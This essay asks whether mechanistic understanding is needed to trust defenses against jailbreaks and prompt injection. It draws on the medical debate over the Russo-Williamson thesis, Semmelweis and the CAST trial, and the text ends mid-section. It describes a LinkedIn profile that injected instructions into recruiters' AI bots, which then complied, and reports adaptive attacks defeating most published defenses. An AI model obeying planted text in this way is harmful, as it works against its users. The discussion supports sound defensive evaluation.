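# Is mechanistic understanding necessary to trust defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection?

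## What does it mean to trust a defense, and what kinds of evidence are there?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and companies use such models to build chatbots, search tools and office assistants. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and to follow instructions only from some sources, and attackers try to get around both kinds of training. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. A *defense* is any measure meant to stop either one. Developers mostly judge defenses by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The question is whether that rate is enough to trust a defense, or whether someone must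 also know why the defense works. People in medicine have argued for years over a similar question, whether clinical trials are enough to trust a drug or someone must also know why it works.

### The attacks and the defenses

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which describes tests the company ran on the two models, includes a harmless example of a jailbreak. OpenAI instructs the model to act as a math tutor and not to give away the answer to a problem. A user then tries to trick the model into giving the answer, and the jailbreak succeeds if it does.

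Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a harmless case of prompt injection. A LinkedIn user named tmuxvim used the "About" section of a profile to instruct any AI that scanned it to address the profile's owner as "My Lord" and to write only in the Old English of the year 900. Recruiters' bots scan these sections to tailor their messages, and the recruiting spam began to arrive in the requested style.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Jailbreaks are mostly meant to elicit content that is dangerous to the public, while injections mostly target particular people, whose files an assistant might delete or whose private data it might send to a stranger. Terminology varies across the field. NIST (2025), the US standards agency,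 classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" and uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks like the LinkedIn example.

Injections are possible because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one stream of text. Tags mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls these parts *roles*. But the tags are only more input to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that nothing in a current language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

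Defenders intervene at different points along this path. The easiest measure is to change the prompt. "Spotlighting" uses special markers to separate instructions from outside material, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the outside material. Developers can also train the model further, either on examples of attacks or on conflicts between instructions. OpenAI, for example, trained its models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. A filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's input or output and substitutes a stock refusal when it flags something. Activation monitors check the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The surveys *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and *SoK* (2025) both list such monitors.

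The remaining option is to limit what the surrounding software lets the model do. David C passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An assistant that reads mail from strangers then could not use any tool that a stranger should not control.

These categories overlap. Circuit breakers, a technique that retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful requests, appear under training in Nasr and colleagues' list, which groups defenses by how engineers make them. *SoK* groups defenses by what they alter, so it puts circuit breakers under direct modification of the model.

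### What "this defense works" claims

"This defense works" has the same form as "aspirin relieves headache", which Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, uses as a sample causal claim. Spelled out, it comes to this: *adding defense D to system S lowers the success of attackers of class A under conditions C.* In terms of probabilities,

P(attack succeeds | S with D, A, C) < P(attack succeeds | S without D, A, C),

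and D must be what makes the difference. Leaving out any of the letters makes the claim vague. A correlation in medicine, as Williamson points out, always holds relative to a specified population, and a drug that helps one group of patients may do nothing for another. Class A plays the part of the population.

Conditions C cover what the attacker can see and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have full access to the model, attackers who can send queries and see the probabilities behind each answer, and attackers who see only the answers. C should also require the system to remain useful, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI's system card accordingly reports both safety scores and the share of harmless requests that each model complied with (0.84 for o3 and 0.81 for o4-mini).

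The choice of A matters most. Suppose A is a fixed list of n attacks, written without the defense in mind, as in a *static test*. Write s(a, D) = 1 if attack a succeeds against the defended system and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate is then

(1/n) × [s(a₁, D) + … + s(aₙ, D)].

If 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a defense and one succeeds with it, then the defense works, but only against those 100 attacks and only as long as the system stays the same. OpenAI's card has figures of this kind. The company ran o3 on StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreaks, and judged 97% of the outputs not unsafe.

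Now let A be people who adapt. An *adaptive attacker* studies the defense D, tries an attack, looks at the result and tries again. The attacks depend on D, so they can't be listed before D exists. The quantity to measure is now the share of goals for which the attacker finds *at least one* attack a with s(a, D) = 1 within a budget b of time, queries and computing power.

The defense therefore blocks some attacks and also changes which attacks arrive. A static test holds the set of attacks fixed, so it measures only the first effect. In the terms of causal inference, it measures a direct effect, while the buyer of the defense wants to know the total effect. Antibiotics are a partial parallel because they change the bacteria they are used against, but attackers, unlike bacteria, may well study the defense beforehand. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the defense,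 a convention in security that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

In practice, a defense can meet one version of the claim and fall far short of the other. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past most of twelve published defenses more than 90% of the time, though the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. The adaptive version is also harder to test, because it covers the best attack that anyone in the class could find, and a test samples only the attacks that somebody did find. *Red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to defeat a defense as a real attacker would, is an attempt to include strong attacks in that sample.

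Williamson's account of "establishing" a causal claim helps explain what it would take to trust a claim that a defense works. A claim is established when it meets the standard for serving as evidence in judging further claims. This requires high confidence both that the claim is true and that new evidence will not call it into question. Williamson separates this from acting on a claim as a precaution, which can be sensible on much weaker evidence when the action takes few resources or doing nothing could cause serious harm. A company that puts an inexpensive filter in front of its chatbot in case it helps is taking a precaution. The company *trusts* the filter once it connects the chatbot to the payroll system because the filter is there. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to rely on a defense in this way.

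### Difference-making and mechanism

There are two kinds of evidence for a causal claim, and aspirin illustrates both. Researchers can give aspirin to one group of people with headaches and a dummy pill to a similar group, then compare how many feel better after an hour. This provides *difference-making evidence*, which shows that the outcome changes with the supposed cause. Howick (2011) observes in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that whatever happens between pill and relief is mostly a "black box" in such comparative studies. Comparing attack success rates with and without a defense provides the same type of evidence.

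Laboratory work has since shown that aspirin blocks an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which heighten pain. This is *evidence of mechanism*, meaning evidence that some process links cause to effect and could account for the observed correlation.

*Mechanistic reasoning* is inferring what an intervention will do from what someone believes about a mechanism. A chemist who finds that a new compound blocks the same enzyme, and concludes before any trial that it will relieve headaches, is reasoning mechanistically. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on the compound reaching the enzyme in a living person, on the dose, and on nothing else in the body cancelling the effect. Good evidence for one step in this reasoning does not establish the others.

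Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, distinguish difference-making evidence from evidence of mechanisms by what the evidence supports, not by whether it comes from a trial or a laboratory. On their view, a single large, well-run trial could in principle support both a correlation and the existence of some mechanism, if it left no other plausible explanation of the result.

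A plausible story about a mechanism is not evidence that the mechanism exists. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, call a description of a mechanism without good research behind it a "just-so story". One such story is that prompt sandwiching works because the user's request loses influence on the output while the model processes a long stretch of outside text, and repeating the request restores that influence. Concluding from this story that sandwiching will stop injections is mechanistic reasoning. Evidence of the mechanism would have to show that the influence fades, that repetition restores it, and that injections succeed because of the fading.

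### Looking inside a model

Gathering evidence like that is part of *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computation in order to explain its behavior. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it, and the final layer yields a probability for each possible next token. The numbers in between are the *activations*, or hidden states, and they are the main data for interpretability. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. The later layers work only from these numbers, so anything the network has extracted from a passage by the middle of the stack must be in them. However, no engineer chose how the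 numbers encode this information, and they aren't labeled with what they represent.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, the researcher records the activations h for many passages, labels which ones have the property, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for role, meaning whether the network treats a piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In ordinary conversations, the user's text carries a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe could pick up either feature. To separate them, they wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five tags, so that only the tag differed. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but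 not that the network uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model twice, for instance on a request that it refuses and on the same request inside a jailbreak, which it answers. The researcher then repeats the second run, but overwrites the activations at one layer and token with those from the first run. If the model now refuses, that piece of internal state makes a difference to refusal, at least for this pair of inputs. Patching is a difference-making experiment on one part of the model, and its result can serve as evidence of mechanism for the system as a whole. Parkkinen and colleagues treat medical studies the same way, so a trial of a drug's effect on an intermediate step also counts as a study of the mechanism.

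A probe can also be part of a defense, as in some activation monitors. Using one does not mean that the engineers understand the defense. If they know that the probe's score rises during attacks but not what the probe responds to, they have only another correlation.

### How much of a mechanism, and where

Knowing *that* a mechanism exists is different from knowing its *details*. Suppose engineers install a filter, find that attacks fail exactly when the filter flags them, and see the same attacks succeed again when they switch it off. They then have good reason to think that a process running through the filter stops the attacks, though they may not know which features of a text trigger it. Williamson stresses this distinction in medicine, where he takes the call for a mechanism to require only establishing that one exists, and finding out its details is just one way to do that. Illari (2011),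 in *Mechanistic evidence*, likewise asks which mechanism the evidence is supposed to concern and how much evidence of it is needed.

The details of a defense's mechanism can matter a good deal because attackers change what they send. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model might resist a command hidden in a web page. It might recognize that the text came from a web page and therefore not act on it, whatever the wording. Or it might match the command to a pattern from its training, such as requests for files that usually hold passwords. Both models could score the same on a list of familiar attacks, and a tester could be sure that *some* mechanism was at work in each. But a newly phrased attack would fail against the first model and quite possibly succeed against the second.

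How hard it is to explain a defense also depends on where its mechanism is. Parkkinen and colleagues count a medical device's technological components as parts of a mechanism, and Williamson gives the example of an artificial pacemaker, in which an engineered circuit, a signal along a wire and a beating heart together produce the effect. A defended AI system is a similar mixture. If an injected command to send an email fails because the software gives the model no means of sending email, the explanation is in ordinary code, which an engineer can read and check. If the command fails because the model ignores it, the explanation is in the network's weights and activations, where probes and patching are among the few tools available. We may therefore find it easy to explain why one part of a system's defense works and very hard to explain another. Such an explanation also covers only the outcome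 in question. A model that cannot send email, for example, can still give its user a false summary.

### Three readings of "necessary"

Whether mechanistic understanding is *necessary* depends on what it is supposed to be necessary for.

If the question is whether a defense needs mechanistic understanding to work, the answer is no. A working defense needs a mechanism, but nobody has to understand it. Howick notes that aspirin relieved people's pain for a century before anyone identified how it did so.

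Understanding could instead be necessary for a reasonable person to be confident that the defense works. This is a question about evidence, as is the Russo-Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a cause normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism. Williamson calls the thesis purely epistemological, meaning that it concerns how people establish causes and leaves open what causes are. Whether confidence in a defense requires understanding may depend on the attackers. Checking a defense against a fixed list of attacks takes little more than a careful count of how many it stops, but confidence that it will stop people who adapt has to extend to attacks that nobody has written yet.

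Or mechanistic understanding could be necessary as a rule for *certification*, the formal judgment by a developer, auditor or regulator that a defense is good enough for a stated use. The answer here can differ from the answer about confidence, because a rule also has drawbacks and side effects. A regulator might demand an explanation of how a defense works even if red-teaming alone could in principle justify confidence, because the explanation gives auditors something to check when they cannot do enough red-teaming. But where the science cannot yet provide such explanations, demanding them might do harm even if confidence does require them, since developers would have a reason to submit plausible but untested ones, and auditors might accept them.

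## Does establishing a cause require both a correlation and a mechanism?

Much of the current dispute over whether good statistics are enough to establish a cause goes back to *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). In it, the philosophers Russo and Williamson argued that causal claims in medicine need evidence of both physical mechanisms and "dependencies", or correlations between cause and effect. Their view conflicts with the usual practice of evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence in hierarchies. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, rank near the top, while evidence of mechanisms from outside clinical studies ranks near the bottom, if it appears at all. Williamson reproduces a teaching hierarchy from the State University of New York that puts animal and test-tube research below "opinions". Clarke and colleagues argue that evidence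 of mechanisms belongs beside evidence of correlation.

### What the thesis says

People have stated the Russo-Williamson thesis in several ways, and some objections apply only to the looser ones. In Williamson's careful version of 2019, establishing that A causes B in medicine normally means establishing two things:

1. A and B are appropriately correlated.
2. Some mechanism leads from A to B and can account for the correlation.

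Establishing a claim requires high confidence in it, but not proof. Williamson thinks we can sensibly say that researchers had established stress as the main cause of stomach ulcers, and that later work showed they were wrong.

A and B are *appropriately correlated* if, within a stated population, they still depend on each other once we hold the potential confounders fixed. A confounder is a variable that correlates with both A and B, such as a common cause of the two. Let C stand for all the potential confounders together, and suppose that A and B are things that either happen or don't. The condition is then that, for some value c of C,

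P(B | A, C = c) ≠ P(B | not A, C = c).

Howick mentions the old example of storks, which may be most common where birth rates are highest. Suppose this is because rural districts have both more storks and higher birth rates. If we compare rural districts only with each other, the number of storks doesn't help predict the birth rate, so the condition fails.

C should include every variable that might plausibly be a confounder, given what people know about the subject, including its mechanisms. Applying the correlation half of the thesis therefore already involves some knowledge of mechanisms.

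Williamson says "normally" because some causes seem to lack a correlation or a mechanism. For example, an unstable atom may decay to its ground state through either of two intermediate states. Entering one of them causes the atom to reach the ground state but doesn't make that outcome more likely, since the atom would otherwise have got there through the other. A mechanism seems to be missing when the cause is an absence. If a doctor's failure to treat a patient causes a blood clot, no process runs from the failure to the clot, because there is nothing for it to start from.

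This exception seems better kept for cases where we can't redescribe the outcome as something that happens, so it wouldn't exempt every defense against jailbreaks. A defense stops an attack from succeeding, but we can also say that the model prints a refusal. Similarly, parachutes stop people from dying, but we can also say that the parachutist lands slowly, and Williamson says there is excellent evidence of the mechanism of parachutes.

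Finally, the thesis requires researchers to establish only that a mechanism and a correlation exist. They don't need to know the details of the mechanism or the exact size of the correlation.

### The argument from rival explanations

The main argument for the thesis starts from the fact that a correlation can appear in data for many reasons. Williamson lists a dozen besides "A causes B", and the table condenses them.

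| Rival explanation | How the correlation arises |
|---|---|
| Reverse causation | B causes A. |
| Confounding | The study did not adequately control for some factor that correlates with both A and B. |
| Performance bias | Staff can tell who has A and treat those people differently. |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure B differently in people who have A. |
| Chance | The sample is too small, and the correlation is a coincidence. |
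| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one of them is likely to correlate with A by luck. |
| Temporal trends | A and B both increase over time for unrelated reasons. |
| Non-causal links | A and B overlap in meaning, one is part of the other, or a law of physics or mathematics ties them together. |

Most of these have counterparts in tests of AI defenses. After a company installs a filter, successful attacks may become rarer because attackers have moved on to another product. A grader may count vague answers as refusals only when the defended model gives them. A developer may test a defense on twenty collections of attacks and publish only the three best results.

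If some of the rival explanations are true, such as chance, the correlation may not exist outside the sample. If others are true, the correlation is real but A does not cause B. Williamson gives most weight to a confounder that nobody could have suspected from the available evidence. Researchers could then control for everything they should have, find a genuine correlation and still be wrong about the cause.

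Evidence of mechanisms helps with both problems. It can show the direction of causation, which variables to treat as potential confounders, and whether a treatment is likely to change how staff behave toward patients. But the argument so far shows only that a correlation is not enough, not that a mechanism is required, since a larger trial or a better control group also rules out rival explanations.

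Williamson closes this gap with the premise that if A causes B, some combination of mechanisms explains how instances of A produce instances of B. Establishing that A causes B therefore includes establishing that such mechanisms exist. Russo and Williamson reach the same conclusion from how causal claims are used. Doctors use them to predict and control outcomes, which requires a correlation, and to explain why a patient fell ill, which in Russo and Williamson's view requires a mechanism.

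The premise is plausible, but it may prove less than it seems to. A detective who proves from fingerprints on a safe that the butler robbed it has also established that the butler was in the room, without needing separate proof of that first. Similarly, establishing a cause could imply that a mechanism exists without requiring researchers to look for the mechanism first.

### Mobile phones and a plant acid

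Williamson's main example is an evaluation of whether mobile phones cause cancer, published in 2013 by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The largest study, INTERPHONE, had found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, confirmed it. But the agency judged the evidence of mechanisms weak overall, and Williamson reports that it therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation for the correlation. It left open the possibility that phones cause cancer but did not consider the claim established.

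This fits the thesis but is a weak test of it, because a cautious statistician might doubt a correlation at the highest call times whatever the laboratory evidence. Aristolochic acid, which occurs in some Chinese medicinal herbs, is a better test. In 2002 the agency had evidence that herbs containing the acid cause cancer, but only "limited" evidence in humans about the acid itself, so it did not consider it established that the acid causes cancer. When it returned to the question some years later, there was little new evidence from human studies, but the evidence of mechanisms had become strong, and the agency now considered the claim established. The evidence of mechanisms must therefore account for the new verdict.

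An opponent can reply that the agency's practice may be mistaken. Williamson grants that some past discoveries relied on bad methods, but notes that medicine has identified a great many causes in recent times. That gives us some reason to presume the methods behind those discoveries are sound, and anyone who rejects one should explain the cases where it seems to have worked.

### Howick's objections

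Howick argues that researchers don't always need both kinds of evidence, because well-controlled comparative studies can be enough. Doctors accepted several treatments, including aspirin, before anyone knew how they worked. Williamson replies that the thesis requires knowing only that a mechanism exists, not how it works. Williamson also doubts that trials established the effects of aspirin or general anesthesia, since both were in use long before systematic trials.

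Howick also argues that the quality of evidence protects us from error better than its variety does. Bloodletting had support of both kinds, from the theory of the four humors and from doctors who watched patients recover after being bled. A single well-controlled study would have been better evidence than the two together. This is a good reason not to just check that both kinds of evidence are present. But it isn't a counterexample to the thesis that researchers must establish both a correlation and a mechanism, because the evidence for bloodletting was too weak to *establish* either.

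The closest thing to a direct test between the two sides is an experiment on retroactive prayer. In July 2000, Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 and divided them at random into two groups. Someone then said a short prayer for one group, at least four years after the patients had left the hospital or died. The records showed that the patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers (p = 0.04) and hospital stays (p = 0.01).

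Williamson treats the paper as tongue-in-cheek but draws a serious lesson from it. If a large, well-conducted trial always outranked what we know about mechanisms, we should conclude that the prayer worked. We don't, because a process that runs backward in time doesn't fit with well-confirmed science, and that prevents us from drawing the conclusion however good the trial is.

Howick thinks we can dismiss the result on statistical grounds alone. Mortality, the main outcome, was similar in the two groups. It is unclear whether Leibovici had named the other two outcomes in advance, and the median hospital stays differed by only one day. Howick insists that these are recognized weaknesses in any trial, not excuses made up for this one. Howick adds that if such an effect kept appearing in unbiased studies, we should become less sure that it was impossible.

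Both responses reach the right conclusion about the prayer. Howick's criticisms are fair, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have examined the trial so closely if it had tested an antibiotic. The lack of any possible mechanism at least prompts people to look for flaws. It may also be needed as a reason to reject positive results, since Williamson notes that the only available studies of certain homeopathic treatments are positive, which leaves no conflicting results to cite.

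### Semmelweis

Howick's other argument is that people die while medicine waits for a mechanism. The usual example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at Vienna's maternity hospital between 1846 and 1849. The hospital had two divisions. In the first, which trained doctors, childbed fever killed about 10% of new mothers on average, and as many as 30% in some months. In the second, which trained midwives, it killed little more than 3%. The doctors and medical students performed autopsies nearby before examining patients, but the midwives did not. Semmelweis suspected that the examiners' hands carried matter from the corpses to the women. In 1847 he made the examiners wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the first division's death rate fell to about the level of the second.

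Semmelweis also worked hard to rule out rival explanations. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl 2012) shows this from tables that many editions of Semmelweis's book omit as redundant. To test whether overcrowding was to blame, Semmelweis sorted 76 months of records by number of births, number of deaths and death rate, and found that the death rate did not rise and fall with crowding. He also assured readers that nothing else in the first division's procedures had changed when the washing began.

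Many doctors rejected the conclusion anyway. Russo and Williamson read the case as support for their thesis, because doctors did not accept the link until the germ theory of disease provided a mechanism. Howick argues instead that the doctors should have accepted the comparison between the divisions, and that many mothers and babies died because they didn't.

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, asks whether the thesis describes how doctors behave or says how they should. If it is a description, it may be true of the 1840s, but those doctors may have been wrong. If it is advice, it seems to imply that without germ theory we would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis today, however much evidence had built up that disinfecting hands saves lives. Williamson later wrote that the thesis is meant both ways. Broadbent adds that the doctors went wrong partly because they thought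 they already had a mechanism. They believed that bad air spread disease, and they resisted findings that did not fit.

Scholl's account complicates both readings, because Semmelweis did look for evidence of mechanism. In nine experiments, he introduced pus and other fluids into the uteri of rabbits. The rabbits died with changes much like those of childbed fever. He used far more material than a doctor's hands could carry and, as far as anyone knows, had no control animals. Friedrich Wilhelm Scanzoni, an opponent, thought it trivial that such crude treatment made rabbits ill. But Joseph Skoda, a supporter, told colleagues in 1849 that if the animal experiments succeeded, further statistics would matter less.

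The experiments mattered because Semmelweis was making two claims. The hospital figures strongly supported his claim that washing hands in chlorine lowers the death rate, but they left room for doubt about his claim that matter from corpses causes the fever. As Scholl points out, traces of chlorine might have been curing the women, in which case removing the matter would have been irrelevant. Semmelweis needed evidence of mechanism to establish why washing worked, but hospitals could have saved lives by acting on the claim that it did.

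This episode is a poor basis for settling the general question because, as Broadbent remarks, different commentators draw different lessons from it. Giving too little weight to knowledge of mechanisms can also lead to deaths. In the 1980s, doctors had observational evidence that a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body raised survival among newborns with a certain lung condition from about 20% to about 80%. They also understood in detail how the machine worked. Standard procedure still called for randomized trials, so doctors ran at least five, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary.

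Both stories count against a rule that nobody may act until a particular kind of evidence is available, but the thesis allows precautions in the meantime. Handwashing is easy, so the Vienna hospital could have required it while the argument continued.

### Can a trial be evidence of a mechanism?

Before Howick's paper appeared, Williamson objected in correspondence that the two were talking about different things. Howick had taken the thesis to require mechanistic reasoning. Williamson meant it to require evidence *that* some mechanism links cause and effect, which he thought a randomized trial could provide.

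Howick replied that this looks circular. The only apparent way to infer a mechanism from a trial is to assume that any effect found in a trial must have a mechanism behind it. But then the trial has already established causation, and Williamson seems to have conceded that difference-making evidence is sufficient.

Williamson's 2019 paper describes in more detail how trials could establish that A causes B. Suppose enough independent, high-quality trials agree on a large effect to rule out chance, bias and confounding. Suppose researchers can also rule out fishing, temporal trends and non-causal links, and nothing else they know suggests that there is no suitable mechanism. The only explanations left are that A causes B or that B causes A, and either one implies a mechanism. If A came first, A is the cause. Williamson accepts that trials can establish a cause in this way, but says the conditions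 very rarely hold in practice. The cancer agency's evaluation of mists from strong acids may be a rare example.

This argument is not circular, because its premises concern the quality of the trials and the exclusion of rival explanations. But Howick has a point about the order of the steps. The argument establishes causation, in one direction or the other, before it establishes a mechanism. So in cases like these, the second half of the thesis is true, but the mechanism contributes nothing to establishing causation.

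Evidence about mechanisms still matters in some cases, though. One of the premises is that nothing known counts against a mechanism, and no trial can establish that by itself. This premise fails in the retroactive prayer case. Where trials are fewer or weaker, as with aristolochic acid, laboratory evidence can partly compensate.

### Positions in between

Broadbent describes two attitudes among epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations. On the "mechanistic stance", identifying the mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for inferring a cause. On the "black box stance", researchers can infer causes from well-analyzed associations without worrying about what happens between cause and effect. Broadbent doubts that any working epidemiologist holds either view in its pure form, but defends the black box stance on method.

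One argument against requiring a mechanism is that it leads to a regress. A mechanism is made of smaller causal links. If we may not believe in a link until we have identified its mechanism, each smaller link needs one too, and so on. Either the search never ends, or it ends at links with no known mechanism, which we may not believe in under the same rule. Either way, we would have no causal knowledge. Yet Turks knew for centuries that adding water turns the liquor raki cloudy, without knowing why.

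Broadbent nevertheless thinks that causal claims in epidemiology are best understood as claims that some mechanism exists. We can know that something is holding up the floor without knowing what it is, and a well-supported causal claim gives researchers a reason to look for the mechanism. This view is close to Williamson's, because the regress argument works against requiring researchers to identify the mechanism, and Williamson requires only that one exists. The remaining dispute is whether researchers need evidence of a mechanism before they can establish a causal claim, or whether they can infer from an established claim that a mechanism exists.

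Smoking is the hardest case for anyone who says that establishing a cause requires establishing a mechanism. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether some common cause might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. It concluded that smoking itself causes the disease, and it suggested restrictions on smoking in public places. By 1976 Richard Doll and Richard Peto had twenty years of observations on British doctors. Nobody had confirmed a mechanism by then, but it seems wrong to say that the cause had not been established.

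The philosopher Donald Gillies, who has also defended evidence of mechanisms with Williamson, weakens the thesis in response. He holds that researchers must establish the correlation, but the mechanism need only be plausible. He counts a mechanism as plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested that mechanism. In 1976 people knew that smoke carries many chemicals into the lungs and that some chemicals start tumors, which made a mechanism plausible. An appealing story is not enough, which matters because people can nearly always think of one.

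Gillies's version and Broadbent's understanding of causal claims are compatible if we separate what we need to reach a causal claim from what accepting it commits us to. A plausible mechanism may be enough to reach the claim that smoking causes cancer. Once we accept that claim, we are committed to there being an actual mechanism, much as the detective is committed to the butler's having been in the room.

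Illari attributes much of the disagreement over the thesis to ambiguity. The thesis requires far more if "mechanistic evidence" means a type of evidence, such as laboratory work, than if it means any evidence about a mechanism. Illari concludes that two weaker versions of the thesis are worth supporting, but not the stronger ones.

Others drop the requirement for both kinds of evidence altogether. Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, examined research on how a country's institutions affect its unemployment rate. Economists in this field used both kinds of evidence extensively, but they had established one of the three causal claims Claveau analyzed on mechanistic evidence alone. They combined the two kinds when they could, which Claveau considers an ordinary case of scientists seeking varied evidence.

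Perhaps either a correlation or a mechanism is enough if the evidence for it is strong, and mechanisms matter mainly for understanding a cause once we have established it. Howick's example of large goiters, which are swellings of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway, gives this view doubtful support. Radiotherapy shrinks goiters, so it should help patients breathe, and Howick thinks doctors could rely on this reasoning before a trial confirmed it. But the evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goiters safely came largely from clinical studies, so the reasoning combined the results of earlier comparisons and did not rest on mechanistic evidence alone. Claveau's case supports the view better, but it is only one claim about unemployment, which is weak evidence given medicine's poor record with untested reasoning.

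### The versions that survive

Two strong versions of the thesis fail. The first requires researchers to describe a mechanism before they believe a causal claim, but the regress and the case of smoking rule it out. The second requires two separate sources of evidence, such as a trial and a laboratory study, which Williamson does not ask for. Four weaker versions remain, and each applies to any claim that C causes E, including the claim that a filter reduces successful prompt injections.

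Williamson's thesis is the *existence version* of the requirement. To establish that C causes E, one must establish both that they correlate when potential confounders are held fixed and that some mechanism linking them can account for the correlation. Evidence from any source can count toward either. Smoking is the hardest case for the thesis. For the filter, the thesis requires good evidence that something the filter does is stopping the injections.

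The *plausibility version*, which is Gillies's, requires establishing the correlation and showing that existing knowledge makes a mechanism from C to E plausible. It handles the smoking case better. It asks less of the filter's developers, but they would still have to point to independent knowledge about how such filters behave, and an explanation made up to fit the test results would not be enough.

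On the commitment version, anyone who accepts that C causes E must also accept that some mechanism connects them. Later findings can therefore overturn a causal claim, although this version gives no instructions for gathering evidence. If engineers found that the filter had been switched off throughout the test, they would have to withdraw the claim that it stopped the injections, however large the drop in the attack success rate.

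On the variety version, a claim that C causes E is less likely to be spurious when both kinds of evidence support it, because the two kinds tend to go wrong in different ways. Howick is willing to accept something like this, but denies that it is still Russo and Williamson's thesis. This version makes evidence of mechanism useful but not necessary. How useful it is depends on its quality and on how much doubt remains after testing the filter.

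## When did mechanistic reasoning mislead clinicians, and why?

People who distrust evidence of mechanism usually point to its record in medicine. In several well-known cases, doctors believed they understood how a treatment worked, gave it to large numbers of patients, and later learned from comparative studies that it was useless or harmful. They often cite the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that steadied patients' heartbeats more than doubled their risk of dying.

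### From extra beats to sudden death

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber squeezes too early, before it is full. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts what doctors thought could happen next. Extra beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a state of electrical chaos that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Two drugs that doctors took up in the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, were very good at suppressing extra beats. The reasoning therefore ran:

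drug → fewer extra beats → less fibrillation → fewer sudden deaths

The evidence for these arrows was uneven. Studies had shown directly that the drugs suppress extra beats, and nobody doubted that fibrillation kills. But the middle arrow, from extra beats to fibrillation, rested largely on a correlation. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) reports that heart attack survivors with more extra beats had about four times the death rate of others. The same correlation would appear if badly damaged hearts produced extra beats and also tended to fail, even if the extra beats didn't cause the failure.

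### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. Enrollment began in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried each patient on one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine), looking for one that cut the extra beats by at least 80%. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they succeeded with 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

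This design compared only people whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so a failure to suppress those beats could not explain a bad result.

The original plan was to test only for a benefit (a one-tailed test). Before enrollment, a monitoring board of independent experts added a limit for harm. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, with the groups labeled "Drug X" and "Drug Y". The numbers were small, and the board chose not to learn which group was which. By April 1989 the results had crossed the limit for harm, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. DeMets and Friedman give the final counts for these two drugs from the trial's 1991 report.

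| Outcome | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Death from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Of the 63 patients on the drugs who died or had a cardiac arrest, doctors resuscitated seven, so 56 died. On placebo, they resuscitated one of 26, so 25 died. Published accounts give different death counts because some include the resuscitated patients and others use the interim figures from 1989. In the final counts, 8.3% of patients on the drugs and 3.5% of those on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest over an average of ten months, a difference of about one patient for every 21 treated.

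The trial continued with moricizine alone, and the investigators added a placebo comparison to the two-week period before the main study. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly. The first part of CAST had no such comparison, so any deaths that encainide and flecainide caused in the first days of treatment are missing from the table.

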